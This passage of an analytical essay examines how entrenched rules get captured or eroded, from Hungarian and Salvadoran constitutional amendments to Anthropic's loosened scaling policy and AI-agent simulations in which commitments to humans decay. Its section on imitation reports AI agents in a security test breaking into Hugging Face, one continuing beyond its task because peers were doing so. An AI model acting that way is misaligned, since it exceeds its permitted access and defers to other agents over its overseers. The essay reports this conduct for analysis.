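Tisza has promised to give up the advantage it is using. Its legal spokesman said in July that it would pass a more proportional electoral law within two years, so that no single party is likely to win two thirds again, according to Info.sk's *Éra Viktora Orbána sa už nezopakuje!*. Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar begins new Hungarian Constitution* (2026) reports that the government began drafting a new constitution in September and plans a referendum on it in the summer of 2027. Passing the electoral law before Tisza next faces the voters would be good evidence for its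 account of its motives.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's 1983 constitution had a safeguard that appeared stronger. Under article 248, one legislature had to approve an amendment by a simple majority and the next had to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. The article also forbade any change to the principle that the presidency must alternate between people.

Nuevas Ideas, the party of El Salvador's President Nayib Bukele, won a large majority in the 2021 legislative election. On 1 May, in its first session, the new legislature dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In September the new judges ruled that a president could serve two consecutive terms, although lawyers had long read the constitution as forbidding it. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) had already described this pattern in several countries, where courts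 had attacked the core of electoral democracy, in some cases by abolishing presidential term limits.

In 2023 the legislature cut its own size from 84 seats to 60 and adopted a seat-allocation formula that favours large parties. In the February 2024 election, Bukele won about 85% of the vote and his party took 54 of the 60 seats.

Two days before its term ended at the end of April, the old legislature approved an amendment to article 248 itself. The new legislature ratified the amendment on 29 January 2025 with 57 votes. From then on, a single legislature could both approve and ratify an amendment if three quarters of its members agreed. In a single day, 31 July 2025, the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six and abolish the run-off. It also brought the next presidential election forward to 2027.

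The change to article 248 followed the letter of the article, since two legislatures approved it, the second by at least two thirds. But the article was supposed to let voters judge a proposal when they elected the second legislature, and this time they had elected it before the first one voted. Bukele's supporters say that abolishing term limits only lets people keep a president they want. He is popular, mainly because gang violence has fallen so much. The next legislature could still restore the old rule, but voters who change their minds about Bukele will have to remove him under electoral rules and judges that his own party chose.

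### Why the protected rule falls last

In all three countries, the government reached its main goal only after changing less conspicuous rules or institutions. South Africa's government changed who would vote in the joint sitting and who would judge the result. Hungary's new majority repealed the four-fifths rule and remade the court while it wrote its constitution. In El Salvador, Bukele's party replaced the judges, reshaped the legislature, and rewrote the amendment rule, in that order, before removing the term limit from the constitution.

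Changing the supporting rules before the protected one makes sense for a government that wants to avoid a fight it might lose. Opponents watch the protected rule, and judges expect to defend it. The supporting rules, such as those on the number of senators or the committee that nominates judges, usually have weaker protection, and there are respectable reasons to change any of them. The government can therefore deny that an early change threatens anyone, and it already has the votes to change the protected rule by the time the threat is obvious.

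Community E could do what South Africa's government did when it enlarged the Senate. Suppose the five communities agree that two thirds of them must approve any change to the shared rules. E then needs three of the other four to raise its growth cap. But if the rules don't say who may found a new community, E can divide itself into eight. E's eight communities are then two thirds of the new total of twelve, enough to raise the cap. E can do this without attacking anyone, trapping anyone or growing faster than the rules allow.

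### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

El Salvador's legislature used article 248 to replace the procedure in article 248. Some philosophers of law have doubted that this kind of change can be valid at all. The Danish jurist Alf Ross gave the best-known argument in the journal *Mind* in 1969. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The constitution may be changed by procedure P and in no other way.
2. Using procedure P, the legislature enacts that the constitution may be changed by procedure Q and in no other way.
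3. Therefore the constitution may be changed by Q and not by P.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, the source of the legislature's authority. Ross held that no valid argument can have a conclusion that contradicts its own premise, so the new rule cannot get its validity from the old one. He accepted that countries do change their amendment rules, and explained this by arguing that every legal system rests on an unwritten basic norm. This norm requires people to obey the authority named in the amendment rule until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. On his view, nobody can amend the basic norm by legal means.

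The contradiction seems to disappear once the rules have dates, because P was the only procedure until the change and Q has been the only one since. Ross largely concedes this by including the word "until" in his own norm. But dates don't settle how much a legislature may do to its successors, which is what matters for capture.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of parliamentary sovereignty. A parliament with *continuing* sovereignty can make or repeal any law at any time, except that it cannot limit its successors. A parliament with *self-embracing* sovereignty can limit them, which leaves later parliaments with less power than it had. Hart compared this to an old question about omnipotence. A god could be all-powerful at every moment or have the power to give up some of that power forever, but not both.

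Under continuing sovereignty, the Hungarian parliament of 1995 could not have bound a later parliament with the same two-thirds majority, even by requiring a four-fifths vote. Under self-embracing sovereignty, it could have, if it had drafted the four-fifths paragraph properly. Hart thought the kind of sovereignty a parliament has depends on which rule the country's courts and officials actually accept, rather than on logic. In his day, English courts accepted continuing sovereignty.

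In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber points out that legislatures have often used their amendment rules to change those same rules, and that courts and citizens have treated the results as law. In Denmark, Ross's home country, the old rule required the support of 45% of all eligible voters in a referendum, and in 1953 the Danes used it to adopt a constitution that requires only 40%. Suber argues that if lawyers routinely do what a formal proof rules out, we should doubt that legal validity works like a formal proof. In his view, people make a rule valid by accepting it, and they can accept a rule even if it paradoxically replaced the one that authorized it.

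Suber's reply is convincing about how law works, but it offers little protection against capture, which has to come from the text and the institutions around it. If validity depends on acceptance, it depends heavily on what judges accept, and governments often choose the judges. South Africa's enlarged court, for example, accepted the enlarged Senate. Ross's argument would not have protected the Coloured voters either, since their opponents could have conceded every step of it and voted the same way.

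### Double entrenchment

The usual way to protect an amendment rule is *double entrenchment*, which means giving the rule that sets a threshold the same protection as the rules behind the threshold. Let *r* be the share of votes needed to change a protected rule, and let *m* be the share needed to change the clause that sets *r*. A group that can muster *m* can lower *r* first and change the protected rule afterwards, so the real protection is whichever number is smaller:

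real protection = min(*r*, *m*)

In Hungary, article 24(5) required a four-fifths vote, but two thirds of members could amend the paragraph itself, so a two-thirds majority was enough to get around it. Double entrenchment prevents this by making the majority needed to amend a rule equal to the majority the rule requires. One more sentence in article 24(5), saying that only four fifths of members could change the paragraph, would have raised the number of votes needed from 258 to 309, and Fidesz and its ally had 263.

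Even then, the text would have had a second gap, because the four-fifths rule applied only to preparing a new constitution, while article 24(3) allowed two thirds to amend the existing one. The same 263 members could have rewritten the old constitution article by article without calling it new. To close this gap, the highest threshold would also have had to apply to major amendments, however their authors described them.

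South Africa already had double entrenchment. Section 152 protected itself by the same two thirds as the Coloured vote, and the government never lowered that threshold. It went through rules that the formula above leaves out. If *s* is the majority needed to change who votes on amendments and *j* is the majority needed to change who interprets them, the real protection becomes

min(*r*, *m*, *s*, *j*)

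In South Africa *r* and *m* were two thirds, but *s* and *j* were only a simple majority. The obvious remedy is to entrench these other rules as well, which in the five-community settlement would mean protecting the definition of a community and the appointment of the tribunal as firmly as the growth cap. This remedy has two limits. A captor can also work through voter registration, constituency boundaries or control of the media, and no drafter will think of every route. And if the founders made mistakes in the extra rules, giving those rules the highest protection makes the mistakes hard to correct.

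When a threshold is counted in seats, the protection it gives people also depends on how the electoral system turns votes into seats. If seats had been strictly proportional to votes in 2010, Fidesz and its ally would have won about 205 of the 386, far short of two thirds. Tisza's planned electoral law would therefore do more to protect Hungary's constitution than a slightly higher threshold.

Double entrenchment, in which the amendment rule also governs changes to itself, offers almost no protection against a party as dominant as Bukele's. El Salvador's Article 248 was entrenched this way, but the legislature that completed the change to it had 57 of 60 votes, or 95%. Any threshold high enough to stop that majority would have let three members block every amendment.

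Double entrenchment can also protect a captor's rules. If Fidesz had protected its constitution with a doubly entrenched four-fifths rule in 2011, Tisza, with 141 of 199 seats, would have been 19 votes short in 2026. Most of what it has undone would still be in force. A sensible precaution is to let a legislature impose a threshold only by a vote that meets it. Fidesz and its ally, with 68% of the seats, could not then have imposed an 80% threshold on their successors. This rule needs double entrenchment too, or a captor would repeal it first.

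A group can also avoid an amendment rule by claiming to replace the constitution rather than amend it. Braver (2018), in *Putting “Abusive Constitutionalism” and Populism in Perspective*, notes that Landau worries especially about leaders who invoke the people to call an illegal constituent assembly, which then writes a constitution that concentrates power. These leaders say that the old amendment rule no longer applies to them.

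## How does competition weaken rules that no one set out to capture?

The governments in South Africa, Hungary and El Salvador each knew which rule they wanted to remove, but competition can weaken a rule even when nobody wants it gone. If obeying a rule holds some competitors back, they may relax it to catch up with the rest, or keep it and shrink until hardly anyone still follows it. New Jersey and the AI company Anthropic both relaxed demanding rules that their competitors did not share.

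### New Jersey and Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs the relations between its directors and shareholders. By 1880 nearly every state had a general law of incorporation. A state could have used its law to keep out corporations that did nothing for the public, but other states would have undercut it to win the fees and taxes. The SEC Historical Society calls this practice by its common name, "chartermongering". New Jersey was the most successful at it. From 1889 it let its corporations own stock in other companies, which suited the industrial combinations of the day, and it eventually earned so much from corporations that it needed no other revenue.

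Woodrow Wilson, elected governor of New Jersey in 1910, wanted to restrain these corporations, and in 1913 the state passed seven laws known as the Seven Sisters. *Railway Corporation Gets Out of Jersey*, a newspaper report from that February, describes an early reaction by a company that owned street railways in several parts of the country. It took out a Delaware charter with the same capital as before, which one of its directors called merely a precaution. Delaware had passed a similarly permissive law in 1899, so companies that moved there could carry on much as they had. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) gives the usual account, in which Wilson's reforms set off an exodus.

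New Jersey repealed the laws within five years, which made its law permissive again, but the corporations stayed in Delaware. According to *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015), whose title is a warning to Delaware about a bill of its own, the repeal came too late to undo the damage.

The order of events doesn't prove that the Seven Sisters caused the whole move, since Delaware had been competing on similar terms for fourteen years. But New Jersey clearly could not keep both a strict law and its corporate business, and it eventually lost both. Nobody had to capture its legislature, because Delaware could get the fees it wanted, and company directors the fewer restrictions they wanted, without any say over New Jersey's law.

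Companies could escape New Jersey's rule by choosing another state's law, but federal antitrust law applied to them wherever they incorporated. The shared rules of a pluralist settlement are meant to work like federal law, but they could come to work like New Jersey's if each community applies them itself. Suppose each of the five communities measures its own growth under the 10% cap. E could decide that a copied mind counts as a new person only after it has run for a year. Digital minds in stricter communities would then have a reason to move to E, and those communities would have a reason to count the same way. The text would still set the cap at 10%, but actual growth could be much faster.

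### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level required. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise.

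The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

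In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) describes three further difficulties. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards at all, a point for which Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

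The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promised the same if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Outside those situations, the stricter standards are recommendations to the industry.

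The company's leaders made this decision deliberately, but it can still be called drift because it came at the end of a series of smaller changes. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI trace one of these changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 reversed the starting point, so the company begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

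The policy's changelog lists other changes that loosened it, each with a practical reason. In October 2024 the company doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger. Some changes tightened the policy, including new thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes. A promise to pause still became a promise to pause under certain conditions, though it is hard to point to a step that a reasonable person would have had to object to.

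Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition may not have been the only pressure, though. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* says the company changed its pledge after a Pentagon pressure campaign, which the company did not mention among its stated reasons.

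Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old policy when making important decisions and will now find it harder to trust any laboratory. He still thinks announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

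Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might, though he admits that it was easy to think otherwise. The policy's text supports him. The comparison with Ulysses never fitted, because Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer can propose a change at any time, and the board can approve it after consulting a separate trust. The company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

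Chris Painter, director of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told TIME that he liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect if no fixed threshold forces anyone to stop. Williams and Freund fear that some of the eleven companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They still approve of the change on balance, partly because they never thought the company would probably pause.

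They also report an argument for the change that would hold even without competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could place a heavy burden on the company, so it had a reason not to. A burdensome rule gives people a motive to distort the measurements that trigger it, and E would have the same motive if it counted its own population. But this also seems a good argument for having someone else do the measuring. Version 3.0 requires outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

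### A farming game

Anthropic dropped its promise before it had to pause, so we can't know whether the company would have lost its position by keeping it. In a model, we can at least see what happens to both kinds of competitor. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the Princeton economist Sylvain Chassang models whether a population of AI agents would keep looking after humans if their principles could evolve.

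Each agent runs a farm and follows a short written constitution. Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In every round they do three things:

1. Each farm chooses which of two seeds to plant.
2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and they read each other's constitutions. If both agree to trade, they make beer. If either refuses, they make none.
3. Each farm divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and its own expansion.

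Some farms then die. The more beer a surviving line has invested in expansion, the better its chance of winning each vacant farm, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution. A farm that has *b* units of beer and sends a share *s* to humans invests the remaining (1 − *s*)*b* in expansion. A farm that sends half its beer to humans therefore expands half as fast as a selfish farm that makes as much beer.

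The farms also revise their constitutions after every round. In the simulation, a constitution can hold ten principles of up to fifty words each, and it is the farm's only memory. A farm that discovers a good seed has to record it there, so the note competes for space with the promise to humans. The instructions tell the agents to keep their existing principles unless they can merge them without losing information, so nobody asks them to become selfish. But they revise in light of the farm's latest performance, which sending beer to humans never improves.

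This makes the game a harsher test than many shared rules would face. Chassang contrasts it with a well-known theory of human altruism, in which people who punish cheats help their own group prosper. His farms gain nothing as a group from giving beer away. A ban on attack is easier to sustain because communities benefit from keeping the peace with one another. The growth cap is more like the beer, because it restricts E for the benefit of the other communities.

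### Who checks the checkers?

A farm can protect the promise to humans by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. Chassang studies this mathematically before he simulates it. He reduces each constitution to a list of yes-or-no traits: whether the farm shares, whether it refuses partners who don't share, whether it refuses partners who don't refuse such partners, and so on. In a very large population, a type's share grows at the rate

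(*f* − *f̄*) / *f̄*

where *f* is the type's fitness and *f̄* is the average fitness. Fitness is the fraction of beer that a farm keeps for expansion multiplied by the fraction of its meetings that end in trade.

His Proposition 1 shows that any finite chain of such rules is unstable. Suppose that every farm shares half of its beer with humans and refuses to trade with farms that don't. These farms check whether their partners share, but not whether their partners check others. A mutant farm that shares but trades with anyone keeps all its partners, so it does at least as well as the rest and nothing drives it out. Adding a rule against such farms only moves the problem up a level, because nobody enforces the new rule. Farms can drop the highest rule without penalty, and then nothing enforces the rule below it.

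Chassang's equations also show how far checking can decline before anyone notices. Let *a* be the fraction of farms that still share but have stopped checking. A rare selfish farm keeps all its beer but can trade only with these farms, so its fitness is *a*. Farms that share have a fitness of one half. Selfish farms therefore die out while *a* is below one half and spread once it is above. Until then humans get their full share of the beer, so the population looks healthy even as fewer farms check. In the five-community settlement, A, B, C and D might all promise to stop trading with E if it breaks the cap. But D has no reason to keep that promise if nobody would penalise it for quietly trading with E, and this may not become apparent until E breaks the cap.

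Proposition 1 also shows that the process ends in a stable population of purely selfish farms. A farm that starts sharing expands more slowly than its neighbours, and a farm that starts refusing selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

### A rule that protects itself

The obvious remedy is a rule that also protects itself. Chassang's "norm enforcers" share with humans and refuse to trade with any partner that lacks any of their rules, including this rule of refusal. This leaves no highest rule that a farm could drop without losing its partners. Double entrenchment closes the same gap in an amendment rule, but in Chassang's case the farms enforce the rule by refusing to trade.

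Proposition 2 shows that norm enforcers can resist rare mutants. Mutants can trade only with one another, so if they make up a fraction ε of the farms, their fitness is at most ε. Norm enforcers have a fitness of (1 − *s*)(1 − ε), because they lose the trades they refuse and give away a share *s* of the rest. When *s* is one half, norm enforcers do better as long as mutants are fewer than a third of the farms.

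Once selfish farms make up more than one third of the population, the same rule works against the norm enforcers. They refuse too many partners and give away half of what they make, so they shrink while the selfish farms grow. If the selfish farms take over, the norm enforcers would have to reach two thirds of the population before their strictness helped them grow. A single small invasion in an infinite population never gets near these limits, which is why Proposition 2 holds. In a finite population where mutations keep arising, chance will eventually push the selfish farms past one third, and the norm enforcers need much more luck to come back.

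Proposition 3 measures this for a population of *N* farms, each either a norm enforcer or selfish, when mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions. The long-run fraction of time in which every farm is a norm enforcer is

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1))

With ten farms that share half of their beer, this is (1/2)⁹ / (1 + (1/2)⁹) = 1/513, or about 0.2%. The figure is so low because a lone selfish farm is much more likely to take over a population of norm enforcers than the reverse. Its chance against nine norm enforcers is about one in 38, while a lone norm enforcer among nine selfish farms has one chance in 19,683. Chassang thinks even 0.2% is optimistic, since there are more ways to forget a principle than to rediscover it.

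The formula doesn't show how long the collapse takes, which matters a great deal for larger populations. Among a hundred farms, a lone selfish mutant would take over about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so norm enforcers could last almost indefinitely if mutants came one at a time. The main danger is that many farms weaken together. That seems quite likely for AI agents, because agents running on the same model will tend to revise their principles in similar ways.

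### Enforcing only when strong

Norm enforcers fail because they make the full sacrifice their principles require even when they are losing. Chassang's "pragmatic norm enforcers" adjust their behavior to their share of the population. While they are a minority, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans. Once they reach a threshold of at least one half, they trade only with one another. They start sharing with humans at that threshold or a higher one, and share more as their majority grows.

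Proposition 4 shows that this works if pragmatic farms don't start sharing until they make up at least 1/(2 − *s*) of the population, where *s* is the share that counts as full sharing. When *s* is one half, that threshold is two thirds. Pragmatic farms are then always at least as fit as selfish ones, whatever the mixture. A pragmatic farm in a selfish population is therefore at least as likely to take over as a selfish farm in a pragmatic population, and when mutations are rare, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half of the time.

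One half is only the guaranteed minimum. In a numerical check, Chassang assumes that pragmatic farms exclude others once they reach 50% of the population, start sharing at 85% and share fully at 95%. With ten farms, his equations give an all-pragmatic share of about 99%, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers.

The drawback is that pragmatic farms behave exactly like selfish ones when they are in the minority, so humans get nothing from them. Critics of Anthropic's new policy have a similar worry. The company now promises its strictest safeguards when it is ahead or when its competitors are safe too, and Mowshowitz expects it to use its competitors' conduct as an excuse to proceed with almost anything. Chassang is more sympathetic to conditional principles in general, arguing that a principle applied only when its followers can survive may last longer than one that eliminates them.

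But his model supports conditional principles only when their followers can also punish. Pragmatic farms can give beer away without losing population share because, by the time they start, they are numerous enough to shut selfish farms out of trade. If pragmatic farms shared and traded with everyone, selfish farms would outgrow them however common the pragmatic farms were. Anthropic's policy gives the company no comparable power over its competitors. The farms' thresholds are also fixed in advance, whereas Anthropic judges for itself whether its conditions hold.

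### What the simulated farms did

Chassang tested four constitutions with real AI agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for every decision. Each run began with 100 farms, all with the same constitution, and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in every round. He ran each constitution ten times with matching random seeds.

The altruists' constitution required them to return at least 50% of the beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds, which produce nothing. The enforcers also rejected partners who did not commit to returning at least 40%. The norm enforcers added a requirement that partners have rules for choosing their own partners, "including a rule like this one". The pragmatic farms were less ruthless than in the theory. They returned 50% if their partner had promised to share and 30% if not, and they relaxed their restrictions on trade when the population's average fell below 40%.

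| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The constitutions ranked in the order the theory suggests, but the share returned declined over time in all four cases. Every population started with a promise to return half, yet in the last twenty rounds altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers were all returning only about 6%. The pragmatic farms' share stayed above that of the two stricter kinds of enforcer throughout, but it also declined, even though their population should be stable under Proposition 4. Chassang suspects that the theory's assumption of equal mutation rates is the reason.

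The norm enforcers also refused so many trades that they produced 23% less beer than the altruists, and humans got hardly more than they did from the simpler enforcers. Pragmatic farms refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans 25% more beer. With ten runs of each, the 25% difference is only just statistically significant.

The farms usually turned selfish gradually. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans or kept some rule about sharing, but the agents had weakened the commitment, attached conditions to it or crowded it out with notes about seeds and growth. Anthropic's changelog shows a similar pattern. At the end, the farms were still refusing many trades, although little beer was reaching humans. Rules about whom to exclude had outlasted their purpose, which should worry anyone designing a settlement for communities that already distrust one another.

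Chassang got broadly similar results with other AI models. The order was the same in ten runs of each constitution on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and in a single run of each on gpt-5-mini. When he changed how the principles were overwritten, the simpler enforcers finished ahead of the norm enforcers, but the pragmatic farms still came first, as they did in the other tests.

It is less clear that competition caused the decline. In every round, one farm in four had a random slot in its constitution rewritten from scratch. With ten slots, any given principle had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round, so half of the farms would lose their original promise to humans within 28 rounds even if farms expanded at random. Chassang did not run a version with random expansion, which would have separated the effect of these rewrites from that of selection.

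The enforcers' advantage may also come from their constitution, which mentions returning beer to humans in two principles, while the altruists' mentions it in only one. An enforcer that lost its promise would still have a reminder of it. The Qwen3-8B runs are weak evidence for this. Enforcers completed slightly fewer of their trades than altruists (84% against 86%) but sent more of their beer to humans (25% against 17%). Refusing trades probably helped in the main experiment, where the differences in trade were much larger, but we can't tell how much from Chassang's results.

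### How far the farms resemble a settlement

The farms spread their principles by expanding, but principles can also spread by imitation. Chassang compares his model with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had set up a message board, where they exchanged techniques and recruited one another. Investigators found one agent reasoning that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because "peers doing it". Another called the attack unethical and refused. The reports contain no sign that any agent made full copies of itself, so imitation better describes how the attack spread. A shared rule could weaken in the same way, without any community outgrowing another, if each cites its neighbours' breaches to excuse its own.

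Chassang's remedies work only if farms can see one another's constitutions, and a real community could publish a strict constitution and ignore it. Chassang acknowledges this problem, noting that outsiders cannot easily check whether Claude's published constitution guides each of its decisions. He suggests that agents might judge partners by what they do instead. This should work better for the growth cap than for rules about motives, because population is easier to observe.

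Refusing to trade also works only if the farms need one another, as a barley farm needs another farm's hops to make beer. If E's digital minds could produce everything they needed, E would lose little when the other four communities refused to trade with them. Chassang accepts that his approach fails if production becomes concentrated in a few hands.

He chose the high rates of replacement and rewriting to make the simulation cheaper to run, so the speed of the decline doesn't predict how fast a real settlement would decline. The farms also had no outside enforcer or protected text, so a farm could delete its promise to humans after any round without asking anyone. The five communities have a tribunal, and they could require E to win a vote before it grows faster.

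## What is lost when the rules cannot be changed?

Forbidding every change to the shared rules would stop E from using the amendment procedure to raise its growth cap, and would stop the five communities from loosening their rules one reasonable step at a time. But it would also stop them from correcting the rules. If the founders made a moral mistake, its victims would keep suffering from it. A good rule might start to do harm as circumstances changed, and if the harm became bad enough, people might overthrow the whole settlement because they had no lawful way to change part of it.

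### Twenty more years of the slave trade

At the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia warned that their states would not join a union that could end the import of slaves. The other delegates agreed to protect the trade for twenty years. Article I barred Congress from banning it before 1808, and Article V, the amendment rule, barred any amendment to that part of Article I before then. Madison told the convention that twenty years was long enough for the trade to do all the harm anyone could fear from it.

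The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the clause could not be amended until then. The harm this did is hard to measure because we don't know when Congress would have acted if it had been free to. The clearest evidence comes from South Carolina. By 1798 every state had banned the import of slaves under its own law, but South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803. By the usual estimate, traders brought about 40,000 Africans into the state over the next four years, and Congress had no lawful way to stop them. Congress passed a national ban in 1807, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed.

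The expiry date limited the damage. The Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed in March 1861 in a last attempt to keep the slave states in the Union, had no expiry date. It would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress interfere with slavery inside a state. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless. If it had come into force, it would have been an obstacle to the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865.

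Abraham Lincoln hated slavery, yet he said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making this guarantee irrevocable. Founders may therefore entrench a rule they know is bad in order to secure peace. The harm then falls mainly on people who had no part in the negotiations. Digital minds that do not exist yet would be in that position when four human communities and a small E agreed on a growth cap.

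### Two senators each

Article V still protects the other bargain from 1787, each state's equal vote in the Senate. Madison, who came from Virginia, the largest state, thought it unjust from the start. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about 748,000 people, including enslaved people, and Delaware about 59,000, a ratio of roughly 13 to 1.

The gap is now much wider. California had about 39.35 million people in 2025, according to The Center Square's *Census data shows California’s population dropped slightly*, and Wyoming had 588,753, according to Census Bureau figures in Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *State Population Estimates* (2026). The ratio of 67 to 1 is about five times what it was in 1790, although the rule has not changed.

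Whether this is a moral error depends on what the Senate is for. If it should represent people equally, the error was there in 1787 and has grown. If it should protect small states from large ones, the wider gap makes equal votes more useful. The five communities would have the same disagreement. By the thirtieth year, E's members would be more than half of the population but, with one vote for each community, would have a fifth of the votes. The other four would probably say the rule was meant to do this.

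The argument that equal votes in the Senate are a promise has become weaker, though. Delaware could say that it joined the Union because of that promise. California became a state in 1850 and Wyoming in 1890, so neither gave up anything in 1787 in return for an equal vote. Congress can also extend the same protection to a new state by ordinary law.

Some American legal scholars think the states could first repeal the clause that guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate, then change the Senate. They argue that the clause does not forbid its own repeal. Others regard this as a trick. In any case, it would need the approval of 38 of the 50 states, including many that would lose by it.

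### A good rule in changed conditions

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested what happens to small societies of AI agents when conditions change but their rules cannot be changed. Some followed a constitution that a computer search had optimized in advance. Others started without rules and wrote their own as they went along. A third group never had any rules.

The test that matters most here was a public goods game, which economists often use to study cooperation. Six agents played for 40 rounds, and each round worked as follows:

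1. Every agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool.
2. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the agents still playing.
3. Any agent could spend up to three tokens on punishing another, who lost three tokens for each one spent.

After every ten rounds, the game removed the poorest agent, so two of the six were left at the end. If all the agents contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens a round instead of 10. But with six players, a contributed token returns only 0.25 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens while the others contribute.

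The search for a constitution also began with no rules. An AI model proposed rules, the program tested them in simulated games, and the versions that scored well became the starting point for new ones. The winning constitution required agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token on punishing a player who had given less, and announce that they would contribute fully. The self-governing agents instead voted on amendments every ten rounds. Each agent could propose up to two, a simple majority could adopt them, and the agents voted without debating first.

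Niranjani and colleagues scored each society with a formula:

stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

In this game, survival was always one third and recorded conflict was always zero, so only productivity could change the score. Productivity was the agents' average wealth divided by what a player would earn from full contribution over all 40 rounds. The highest possible score was about 0.6.

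They then changed the multiplier and left the fixed constitution unchanged. The table shows the average of ten games for each kind of society.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents could amend | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 1.5, agents under the fixed rules easily did best. With a multiplier of 0.75, cooperation loses tokens, because if everyone contributes 10, each gets back only 7.5. The fixed constitution still required full contribution, and its agents did worse than agents with no rules. The self-governing agents could see the new multiplier, and their rules suited it better.

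The fixed societies' score stayed almost level only because it is measured relative to full contribution at the same multiplier. They earned about half as many tokens at a multiplier of 0.75 as at 1.5. A new search at 0.75 would presumably have produced a rule that agents keep their tokens, so the loss came from being unable to replace a rule that had once been the best available.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much a society gains from fixed rules while conditions stay the same. The fixed constitution was ready before play began, whereas the self-governing agents had to write theirs during the game. No agents received the evolved constitution along with the right to amend it. Such a test would have separated the value of good rules from the value of fixing them, and Niranjani and colleagues suggest it as the most promising next step.

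The middle row of the table is also odd. When the multiplier is exactly 1, contributions only move tokens around, so every society should end up equally wealthy on average, but the societies without rules scored lower than the fixed ones. According to the recorded figures, no agents spent tokens on punishment, so something else must have reduced their wealth, perhaps turns they failed to complete. The same problem could explain part of the gap at 1.5.

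### Penalties without an enforcer

In 30 games of three kinds, no self-governing group proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members, and that this explains much of the fixed constitution's advantage.

Reluctance to penalize seems an unlikely explanation, because 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. One rule took 5% from anyone who contributed too little. But the agents wrote these rules as though an official would collect the fines, and the game had none. A settlement with a working tribunal could enforce many of the same rules.

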